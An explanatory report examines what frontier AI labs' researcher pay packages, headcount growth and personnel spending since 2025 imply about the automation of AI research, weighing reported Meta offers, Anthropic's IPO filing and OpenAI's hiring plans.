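# What AI labs' hiring and researcher pay show about the automation of AI research

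## What can a lab's pay and hiring show about research automation?

Since 2025, the companies that train the most capable AI models have paid some researchers record sums and kept adding staff, while their chief executives have predicted that AI will soon do much of the research. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Some observers trust the spending more than the predictions, reasoning that the companies would not pay millions of dollars for a researcher if AI could do the job.

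People in the field call these companies frontier labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) applied the term to five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The word "lab" can mislead, since all five also sell products and many of their employees do no research.

AI researchers work in a loop, which Chan and colleagues split into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which ones to test. They design experiments, which mostly means writing and debugging code and putting together data sets. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and watch for signs of failure. Then they work out what the results mean and use them to come up with new ideas. For example, a researcher might suspect that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. She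 trains a few small models on different mixes, compares their scores, and argues for or against using the new mix in a far more expensive training run. The people who do this work have titles such as research scientist or engineer, though the two roles overlap.

### What would count as replacing a researcher

Research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 described much the same path. First, tools speed up people who still check everything. Later, AI handles whole sub-tasks while people still set the direction. Finally, AI completes the entire research loop by itself. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine a version of this last stage in which 30 digital copies replace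 each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times the research labour.

OpenAI's account of its position in September 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), puts the company somewhere in the middle. Experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now handled much of the troubleshooting. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

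AI replaces a researcher, in the sense that matters for pay, only when it does the whole job well and cheaply enough that the lab wants fewer people. It can take over one task completely without doing that. Mike Krieger, who heads a product group at Anthropic, told a conference in early 2026 that the company's model Claude wrote "effectively 100%" of the code for most of its products, according to the trade publication ITPro. When a user on X then wondered why Anthropic needed engineers, Boris Cherny, the creator of the company's coding tool, replied that someone still has to "prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams" and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cherny was talking about software engineers, and he had an interest in recruiting them. Still, the distinction between automating a task and replacing the person applies just as well to research.

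### Spending as evidence of belief

Labs' statements about automation are hard to take at face value, and it is hard to know whether they overstate or understate it. Labs sell AI agents and raise money on the promise of better ones. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and that this depends on managing investors' expectations. That would push labs' forecasts towards optimism. Chan and colleagues add that a company could dislike publishing evidence that people working with AI far outperform AI alone, because the result would undercut its marketing. But they also note that a company could understate how much research it has automated if it feared government intervention.

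This is why it helps to look at money. Economists infer what buyers want from what they buy and at what price, a method called revealed preference, and one can infer beliefs in a similar way. A town that pays for a sea wall probably expects floods, even if its tourist office says otherwise. But the inference requires some idea of what the buyer wants. If the mayor mainly wanted to create construction jobs, the wall is poor evidence that the town expects floods.

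Analysts already use labs' hiring to infer their plans. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the labs' career pages in March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. For example, they inferred from openings for camera, on-device AI and operating-system engineers that OpenAI was building a portable device with a camera. They warn that a single listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. Posting a listing also costs almost nothing, so a signed contract for a large sum is much better evidence of what a lab believes.

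Such a contract shows the least that the employer thinks the researcher will add to the company's value, though the employer may be wrong. Economists call the extra output that a firm gets from one more unit of an input, here one more researcher, its marginal product. Suppose several labs each expect a certain researcher to add $10 million a year to the value of the company. If one offers her $4 million, it stands to gain $6 million, and a rival can offer $6 million and still come out ahead. The bidding can go on until her pay approaches $10 million. Above that, every lab would expect to lose money by hiring her.

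A cheaper way of getting the same work done sets another ceiling. Write *w* for the researcher's pay, *m* for her expected marginal product and *c* for the cost of having AI do her entire job equally well. A lab that wants value for money hires her only if

*w* ≤ *m* and *w* ≤ *c*.

If a lab pays a researcher $10 million, then either AI cannot do her whole job or having AI do it would cost at least $10 million. The cost, *c*, could be that high because it includes the value of whatever else the lab could have done with the computing power. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that, for models capable of AI research, $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researcher salary. At that rate, a lab with enough computing power and models that could do the whole job would have no reason to keep paying a researcher $1 million.

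### The argument and who has made it

The closest thing to an early statement is Kopytoff (2025), *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, a Fortune magazine article from the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring researchers away from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kopytoff wrote that companies fighting over researchers readily admit that building superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humans, "hinges on the work of actual humans", and that the technology "can't entirely perform its magic on itself", at least for now. This cautious claim allows for a great deal of partial automation and doesn't predict how long the limit will last. Kopytoff also noted that Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a business software company, had just said that AI did up to half of the work there, while the company's website listed dozens of openings with AI in the title or description. The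 listings only weakly contradict Benioff, since a company that relies on AI may well want more people who understand it.

A day earlier, Romero (2025) had gone much further in *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry*. He contrasted the industry's stated timelines for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) with its "revealed timelines", and concluded that no lab was close. His evidence was researchers' behaviour, and he said little about what labs spend. He argued that researchers would not be leaving their labs for others unless all the labs were going to reach AGI together or none were going to reach it, and he thought it unlikely that they would reach it together.

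Researchers have continued to move between labs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described labs struggling to keep people even with enormous pay and vast computing resources. But the same article likens frontier AI to one tightly connected ecosystem, so rival labs might well reach the same milestone within months of each other. Romero also discounts money as a motive because top researchers are already affluent. But someone who expects AI to take over the job in three years has, if anything, more reason to accept a huge offer now.

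An unsigned post, AI Productivity's *Anthropic's SWE Hiring Up 188% While Its Leaders Say AI Will Replace*, makes a cruder version of the argument. It tells readers to watch companies' hiring budgets and ignore what chief executives say on podcasts. The post is worth little as evidence about research because it concerns software engineers and relies on second-hand figures from a job tracker. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, gives part of the reasoning without drawing the conclusion. It treats talent as a bottleneck and says competition will push the price of talent to "staggering levels".

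None of these writers sets out every step. A full version, in its strongest form, would go like this:

1. Frontier labs know better than anyone outside what their own models can do.
2. They would gain more than almost anyone from cheap AI researchers.
3. They nevertheless bid record sums for human researchers, and hire more of them.
4. A company does not pay record sums for work that it could get done far more cheaply by machine.

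So AI does not yet replace the researchers whom the labs are bidding for.

Labs do know more than outsiders about what present models can do. A lab can try an unreleased model on its real work, while outsiders mostly have benchmarks, which Chan and colleagues note focus more on software engineering than on choosing and ranking ideas. The labs' advantage may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. For next year's models, labs still have more information than outsiders, but they too have to guess what the models will be able to do.

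Few people dispute that labs would want AI that does research cheaply. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run the whole research loop, people would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

The record of pay and hiring needs more careful reading, because pay and headcount concern different people. The extreme offers, such as the $100 million packages that Altman accused Meta of offering his staff, go to a small group. A lab could pay one person a fortune for judgement that no model has and still use AI for work it would once have hired a junior researcher to do. Total headcount includes many salespeople, and hiring more of them doesn't show whether a lab could do without its researchers. OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees in 2026 accompanied a push to sell AI to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount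 this year* (2026). In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson counted only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's as research.

The argument rests mostly on the fact that several rivals are bidding for researchers at once. One badly run company might overpay out of panic or vanity, but any lab with a working substitute for its best people could stop bidding and would have every reason to spend the money on computing power instead. The rivals do watch and copy one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

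### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from this evidence, and each one needs something that the four premises do not supply.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a lab's pay and hiring is that AI cannot replace researchers today. The evidence shows only that AI does not replace them, so the conclusion assumes that a lab with a capable enough model would already have made the replacement. That assumption is reasonable for a model that has been in use for a year, but less so for one that finished training last month, since a company needs time to rebuild its work around a new tool. It also fails if the lab has the model but lacks the machines to run enough copies. For the most sought-after researchers, the conclusion still looks right, and it fits OpenAI's description of what its people were still doing in September 2026.

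To draw the stronger conclusion that labs do not expect to replace these researchers during their current contracts, one would need to know how firmly the lab has committed itself and what it thinks a year of the work is worth. Suppose a package is worth $40 million over four years. If the lab pays in equal yearly instalments and can end the contract after the first, it has risked only $10 million and may privately doubt that the contract will last the other three years. If it pays all $40 million at signing, it could equally expect four years of work worth $10 million each or a single year worth $40 million before AI takes over. Ignoring interest, the upfront payment implies that the lab expects the work to be worth at least $40 million in total, but an outsider who sees only that total cannot tell how many years of work the lab expects or how much it values each one.

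The boldest conclusion is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is far off. This assumes that labs can see well beyond the end of the contracts they are signing. It also assumes that automation advances gradually, so that a lab that badly needs researchers now must be many years from not needing them. Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second assumption. AI could take over most research tasks while progress still depended on one thing that only people do, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the usual measures of automation. They propose researcher headcount as one such measure and would read a fall as a sign of automation, but they warn that headcount may stay high, or even rise, until the last bottleneck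 is automated. If they are right, a lab's hiring could look much the same one year before full automation as ten years before.

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a disagreement about the labs' growing use of AI in research. Some observers take it as a sign that full automation is on its way, and others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The hiring record cannot settle this disagreement, because both groups would expect the labs to want good researchers this year.

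Critics of the argument mostly accept that people still do an essential part of the work, but deny that this means automation is distant. One of their main replies is that AI that does part of a job raises the value of the people who do the rest, so pay and hiring can rise while automation advances. Another is that labs pay heavily for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, because the computing power needed to test ideas is scarce. The researchers in Forethought's interviews expected computing power to be a bottleneck even with unlimited AI labour. The third is that a lab that expects to automate research soon may hire harder because of it, since the people it employs now will build the automated researchers and help determine which company automates research first.

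## How much have frontier labs paid researchers since 2025?

Since mid-2025 Meta has reportedly offered a small number of AI researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, while an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab earns about $1 million. The largest figures come from leaks and from rival companies. Much of the pay is in shares, so what a researcher receives depends on how long she stays and how the share price moves, and a reported total can be well above what the lab expected to pay.

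### The $100 million offers

The best-known figure is from Sam Altman, who said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even larger yearly pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting for a new superintelligence group at the time.

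Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman dishonest at a staff meeting that soon leaked, according to Shibu's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (2025). His fuller answer, quoted in *Meta says it's winning the talent war with OpenAI*, was less of a denial. He objected that Altman made it sound as if Meta was offering such sums to everyone. "The market's hot," he told staff. "It's not that hot." But he accepted that there was a market for a very small number of senior people, and complained that Altman was making counter-offers to all of them. Bosworth had good reason to play the figures down, since many of the employees he was addressing had received no such offer. Altman also had reason to make Meta look desperate, because he was trying to keep his staff.

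Both accounts can be true if $100 million was the total pay for the first year rather than a signing bonus. In *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler wrote that the signing bonuses were probably exaggerated but the overall packages were probably real. He quoted a Wired report that Meta was offering up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff. In an earlier post, Siegler had guessed that Altman's figure combined the bonus with a year's pay.

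Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and described the number as a sum of different kinds of pay, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* by the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026). The commentary also reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making offers and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. *An OpenAI researcher who jumped ship to Meta says he didn't get* (2025) reports that Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, said he had not received a $100 million bonus. His denial is probably accurate, but it covers only his own contract.

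### Pang, Deitke and Tulloch

Three reported pay packages are linked to named researchers. Ruoming Pang led Apple's AI models team until July 2025, when Meta hired him for more than $200 million over several years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Apple did not try to match the offer, which was more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Pang's package averages more than $50 million a year if it covers four years, or more than $40 million if it covers five.

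Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old startup co-founder, turned down $125 million from Meta, met Zuckerberg, and then received an offer of about $250 million over four years, according to Asianet Newsable, citing the New York Times. The second offer averages $62.5 million a year, though as much as $100 million could have come in the first year, leaving $50 million for each of the other three. Since Meta doubled its offer, its first was evidently well below the most it would pay. In February 2026, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, still wrote only that Meta had "reportedly offered" the $250 million.

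The largest number, $1.5 billion, is also the most doubtful. Andrew Tulloch had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief. After Murati refused to sell the company to Meta, Mark Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, he offered Tulloch a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, given top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said any package depended on the stock rising. Tulloch refused the offer but joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*.

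| Offer from Meta | Reported total | Term | Average per year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top offers to OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million | 4 years | Up to $75 million | Reported by Wired; Meta disputes accounts of its pay |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | "Several years" | More than $50 million if 4 years | Reported by Bloomberg; he joined |
| Matt Deitke | About $250 million | 4 years | $62.5 million | Reported by the New York Times as agreed |
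| Andrew Tulloch, first offer | Up to $1.5 billion | At least 6 years | At most $250 million | Refused; Meta disputes the description |

A refused offer is still evidence of what a lab was willing to pay, provided that the report is right. A harder problem is that the totals mix cash, such as salary and signing bonuses, with stock. Stock usually vests in stages over several years, and some of it may never vest if the employee leaves or misses a target. Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by TipRanks, gives the best description of Meta's packages. Hires received a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, and the shares were the largest part. Much of the money depended on performance targets and years of service, and recruits could lose part of it if they left early or the stock did badly. Fortune (2025), however, wrote that the stock grants in such deals often vested immediately. Both accounts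 may be true of different recruits, but if someone quits after a year, a deal with immediate vesting costs the lab much more.

If half of a $200 million package depends on targets that the lab thinks the recruit has an even chance of meeting, the lab expects to pay $150 million. The discount for Tulloch's $1.5 billion package would have to be much larger, because reaching that figure required extraordinary results from Meta's stock, which would also have enriched Meta's other shareholders.

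Figures like these also tend to grow when people repeat them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later said that Tulloch had turned down a package with "bonuses worth $1.5 billion". The Journal had given $1.5 billion as the most the whole package could be worth. Reporters also hear about the extreme cases, since a $250 million offer to a 24-year-old makes headlines around the world and people don't leak offers of $900,000. So the named packages show how high the bidding went for a few people, but they are almost no help in estimating what a typical researcher earns.

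Even if Deitke received only a quarter of the reported total, he would earn over $15 million a year.

### What ordinary researchers earn

Pay below the top tier is better documented. At Meta in mid-2025, research scientists earned from $305,000 a year in mid-level roles to $581,000 in senior ones, with a median of around $400,000, according to Fortune. Research engineers could earn up to $440,000 in base salary. Stock and bonuses could double or triple that, so the best-paid engineers might earn $880,000 to $1.3 million in total.

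That is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), which put ordinary researchers' pay at frontier labs at about $1 million a year. The estimate used figures for two middle grades of researcher at OpenAI from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay. The essay also put pay at about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers at universities and more than $30 million for superstars. The superstar figure comes from news reports, probably including some of those above, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

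On these estimates, a frontier lab pays an ordinary researcher about 20 times what a university pays a postdoc, and pays a star at least 30 times what it pays an ordinary researcher. Part of the gap between labs and universities may compensate researchers for lost freedom. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which researchers accepted roughly 20% lower salaries for industry jobs that let them publish, but a discount of that size explains very little of a twentyfold gap.

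Pay data from before 2025 is patchy. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* repeats a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staff costs were about $345,000 per employee when Google bought it in 2014. By around 2023, packages for top software engineers had passed $700,000. These figures cover different companies and jobs and aren't adjusted for inflation. They still suggest that ordinary pay was rising well before Meta's recruiting drive, and that offers as large as Deitke's were new.

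Researchers paid $1 million are arguably better evidence about automation than those paid $60 million. There are far more of them, reports of their pay rely less on rumour, and labs don't hire them simply for their fame.

### Counter-offers and retention

After several researchers left OpenAI for Meta in the summer of 2025, its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that he felt as if someone had broken into his home and stolen something. He promised to start "recalibrating" compensation and to look for creative ways to reward top people, according to Kopytoff, who cited Wired's reporting. Bosworth's complaint about counter-offers suggests that OpenAI was already bidding for individual researchers by then.

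*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by the beginning of 2026 OpenAI was giving more stock than its competitors, had sped up vesting for new employees, and had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. The largest of these bonuses was half a percent of Meta's biggest four-year offers, so OpenAI was not trying to match those offers for everyone who got a bonus.

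Faster vesting makes a job offer more valuable without changing its total. A new hire with $4 million in stock has to stay four years to collect all of it if a quarter vests each year, but only two if half does. The faster schedule lowers her risk that the company will fail or fire her first, but it also gives her less reason to stay after two years. It is a sensible concession when rivals are offering cash, though the company is more likely to lose her if those rivals come back once her stock has vested.

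Apple let Pang leave. Elon Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and told recruits that stock in his company, xAI, had more room to grow. xAI still hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta. Recruits who believed him would accept a package with a lower stated value, which is another reason not to rank labs by the size of their reported offers.

### Have top offers kept rising?

It is hard to tell whether the very top offers have risen since 2025, because most of the prominent moves of 2026 were reported without pay figures. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. It also reported the view that Anthropic paid more than any other lab, but gave no figures for that claim or for the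 three researchers' packages. In May 2026, Epoch AI still cited Meta's "alleged" $100 million packages from the previous summer as its example of extreme pay. This may mean that no better-documented record had replaced them, but it doesn't show that offers had stopped growing.

The evidence from China, whose best labs are some months behind the American ones, is clearer. In September 2026 Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* described pay at every level of the big model companies, based on interviews with recruiters and employees. A researcher at one large company said that an ordinary colleague would now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million the year before. Sought-after new graduates could get 5 million yuan or more. Doctoral interns in the most important teams earned 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned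 about 10,000 yuan a month.

At these companies, at least, pay for promising interns rose fast in the same period that AI agents became much better at coding, even though one might expect AI to take over junior work first.

The Chinese reports disagree about the highest pay. Wallstreetcn reports that a handful of people at each company earn over 100 million yuan a year, or about $14 million. At the start of December, ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) put the pay of elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. The two articles may be describing different groups, but a fivefold gap between reports published within three months of each other shows how imprecise this kind of data is. 宁明亮Seerning gives a similar warning about the highest figures for new graduates, which come from recruiters and social media posts and which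 no company has confirmed.

### How share sales changed what staff hold

Lab employees' largest gains in 2026 came from stock they already had. Private companies sometimes arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from employees. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The Next Web reported that some researchers were also changing jobs to hold a lab's stock before it went public.

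Anthropic went public on November 19 at $83 a share. Its employees held mainly options, which let them buy shares at a price the company sets in advance, and restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to people who stay long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion stock units in the company's prospectus for investors. At $83 a share, they came to $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

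Hardly anyone holds the average amount, because early employees have far more than recent ones and former employees may hold some of the options. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside model which estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. By that estimate, about half the staff had less than a quarter of the average. CNBC estimated that at least 400 early employees held more than $100 million (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*).

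The totals also depend on the day's share price. Shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second, according to Cameron and to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Over those two days, the same awards fell in value from about $312 billion to $247 billion. Days later, the headline of Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, put the staff's gain at $430 billion. The options and stock units alone would be worth that much only if the shares traded at over $150. The $430 billion may include the seven founders' stakes, which were together worth roughly $140 billion at the offer price.

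Most of this wealth is still in unsold stock. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore.

These fortunes are also weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks its researchers are worth. The average option lets its holder buy a share for $2.91, and American companies normally set that price at about what a share is worth when they grant the option. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock at $2.91 would have had a profit of about $27.5 million at the offer price, all of it from the rise in the share price. Anthropic never decided to pay her that much and might well have refused to.

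Anthropic's stock raises the price of hiring its researchers away. On the day of the listing, holders of the 1.03 billion stock units still had to keep working at the company to receive them, so they would lose them by leaving. At the second day's closing price, the units were worth about $91 billion, or an average of $17 million per employee. Meta's offers in 2025 already included payment for stock that recruits gave up at their old companies. A rival that wants an Anthropic researcher now has to pay much more to do the same, so a record offer in 2027 could reflect Anthropic's share price as much as any change in what researchers can do that AI cannot.

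## How fast have the labs grown, and whom have they hired?

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. OpenAI reportedly planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026. These totals don't separate researchers from other staff. Partial evidence suggests that most of the new employees do work other than research, although the number of researchers has probably grown too.

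### Anthropic's headcount

The best figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must do before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures deserve more trust than leaks about individual pay. Anthropic's workforce grew to about 5.6 times its earlier size in 21 months, according to EconoTimes' report on these figures, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

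Anthropic's staff grew about 3.3-fold a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2024, and has grown about 2.7-fold a year since then. The company had 85 people at the start of 2023 and 300 late that year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

One can also estimate the headcount in September 2025. Anthropic's revenue per employee was then $1.4 million over the previous 12 months. It had earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.38 billion in the third quarter, plus probably a few hundred million dollars in the last quarter of 2024. Dividing the total by $1.4 million gives roughly 2,000 employees. (This assumes that Anthropic divides by the number of staff at the end of the period, which fits its 2026 figures.)

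Anthropic added about 3,300 people in the year to September 2026. Partway through that year, Krieger told a conference that Claude wrote practically all the code for most of the company's products. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as showing that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI while it was hiring at this pace.

Anthropic's headcount growth has slowed only a little, less than one would expect if AI had started replacing staff throughout the company. But revenue grew about twelvefold in the same year, and without AI the company might have needed many more than 3,300 new people to keep up. One cannot tell from the total how many hires Claude made unnecessary.

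### OpenAI's plans

In January 2026, Altman told an audience of software developers that OpenAI planned to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to "do so much more with fewer people" (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*).

Less than two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan (Tetley, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Reuters, *OpenAI to Double Workforce to 8,000 by End of 2026*, 2026).

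If the report was right, OpenAI did not plan to slow its growth much. Its headcount had slightly more than doubled each year, from 770 in late 2023 to about 4,500 in March. Reaching 8,000 by December would continue almost exactly that pace. If the 4,500 was really a count from the start of the year, growth for 2026 would be 78%, which is slower, but not dramatically.

| Date | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees |
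|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | – |
| September 2025 | Roughly 2,000 (estimate) | – |
| March 2026 | – | About 4,500 (reported) |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | – |
| End of 2026 | – | 8,000 (reported plan) |

Altman's remark and the reported plan may both be genuine. OpenAI may have changed its mind because it was losing business customers to Anthropic, as credit card payment data mentioned by Semafor suggested. Altman may also have been comparing OpenAI's growth with what it would have needed without AI. In the same talk, he argued that AI would increase the demand for people who can tell computers what to do. Some of the growth might also come from buying startups. In March 2026, OpenAI announced deals to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers, and Promptfoo, a security company.

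The plan still deserves more weight than the remark. Altman was speaking to people who build products with OpenAI's models, and it suited him to describe those models as a way to manage with fewer staff. Leaked plans can mislead too, but OpenAI has also spent money on space for more people. It had taken new offices in San Francisco, bringing its total there to over a million square feet. In April it leased a London office with room for 544 staff, when it had roughly 200 people in the city (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

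It is harder to tell whether OpenAI is on course to reach 8,000. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, but Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026, so there is no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. The outside estimates are poor. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?*, which estimates the workforce from public professional data, gives 10,021 employees in 2026, up from 5,687 in 2025. Even the 2025 figure is well above the 4,500 that the Financial Times reported in March 2026. *Company Insights*, an undated page from the sales software company Unify, gives department headcounts that add up to only 2,659.

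The 76% growth rate in Revelio Labs' data may be more useful than the totals, because the errors mostly cancel if Revelio overcounts by a similar proportion every year. The rate is close to the 78% in OpenAI's reported plan and shows no sign of a dramatic slowdown, but relying on it would be unwise.

### The other labs

Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence unit belong to much larger companies, most of whose staff have nothing to do with training frontier models. Total headcounts for Google and Meta therefore don't show how fast the two labs have grown.

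Much of the news about these labs concerns individual moves, which are a bad guide to growth. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, described low morale and an exodus of talent from Google DeepMind. A lab that is losing staff may recruit heavily just to stay the same size. When xAI recruited from Meta, it added to its own staff but not to the total number of people working at frontier labs. Poaching shows that each lab wants these particular people, but we would need to count arrivals from universities, startups and other industries to show that the labs as a group want more researchers than before.

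### What Anthropic's staff cost

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel, 486% more than in the first half of 2025, which implies that it spent about $538 million in the earlier period. Its revenue grew from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion between the same two periods.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion | 14 |
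| Personnel costs | About $0.54 billion | $3.152 billion | 5.9 |
| Personnel costs as a share of revenue | About 46% | About 19% | 0.4 |

Anthropic's personnel costs fell from 46% to 19% of revenue only because revenue grew even faster than spending on staff, which was nearly six times what it had been a year before. The fall therefore isn't a sign that AI was taking over from staff. If revenue had only doubled, the same personnel costs would have been 136% of it.

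Any lab with fast-growing sales will show the same pattern. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI would have had to raise personnel costs by almost half in three months to keep them at a constant share of revenue.

Revenue is also an odd measure to use for research. Anthropic's sales in early 2026 came from models its researchers had already finished, while many of its employees were working on models it had yet to sell. A jump in demand for the current model makes research staff look cheaper relative to revenue, even if the research is done in the same way.

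Comparing personnel costs with computing costs addresses the question somewhat more directly. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or $2.84 for every dollar it spent on personnel. It made an operating loss of $693 million in those six months (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so its total operating costs were about $17 billion. Personnel accounted for 19% of that, and compute and infrastructure for 53%.

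Anthropic does not seem to have been shifting its budget from people to compute. Its spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter was 382% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That is 4.8 times the year-earlier level, compared with 5.9 times for personnel costs in the first half. The two periods differ, so the gap between these figures means little.

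Both figures cover more than research. Anthropic uses computing power to answer customers' requests as well as to test ideas and train models, and its personnel costs include salespeople and lawyers. The company could have shifted its research budget sharply towards compute while hiring so many salespeople that the overall balance between compute and staff spending stayed the same.

Both costs also depend on price as well as quantity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. So its compute use grew more slowly than its compute spending.

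Anthropic's personnel costs were 5.9 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, with stock-based compensation up $1.9 billion and cash pay up $510 million. Anthropic attributed the rise to headcount growth, but headcount cannot explain all of it. Even if the company had employed only 940 people throughout the first period and a full 5,300 throughout the second, its staff would have multiplied by 5.6. Its average staff probably grew by closer to 2.7 times, in which case the average cost per employee roughly doubled.

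By November, Anthropic's employees were costing it more than $100,000 each per month, according to the headline of Hale (2026), *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The first-half figures support this. Personnel costs averaged $525 million a month, which would be $99,000 each for 5,300 employees, and the company had fewer than that at the time. If it had around 3,200 on average, as steady growth would imply, the monthly cost was about $160,000 each.

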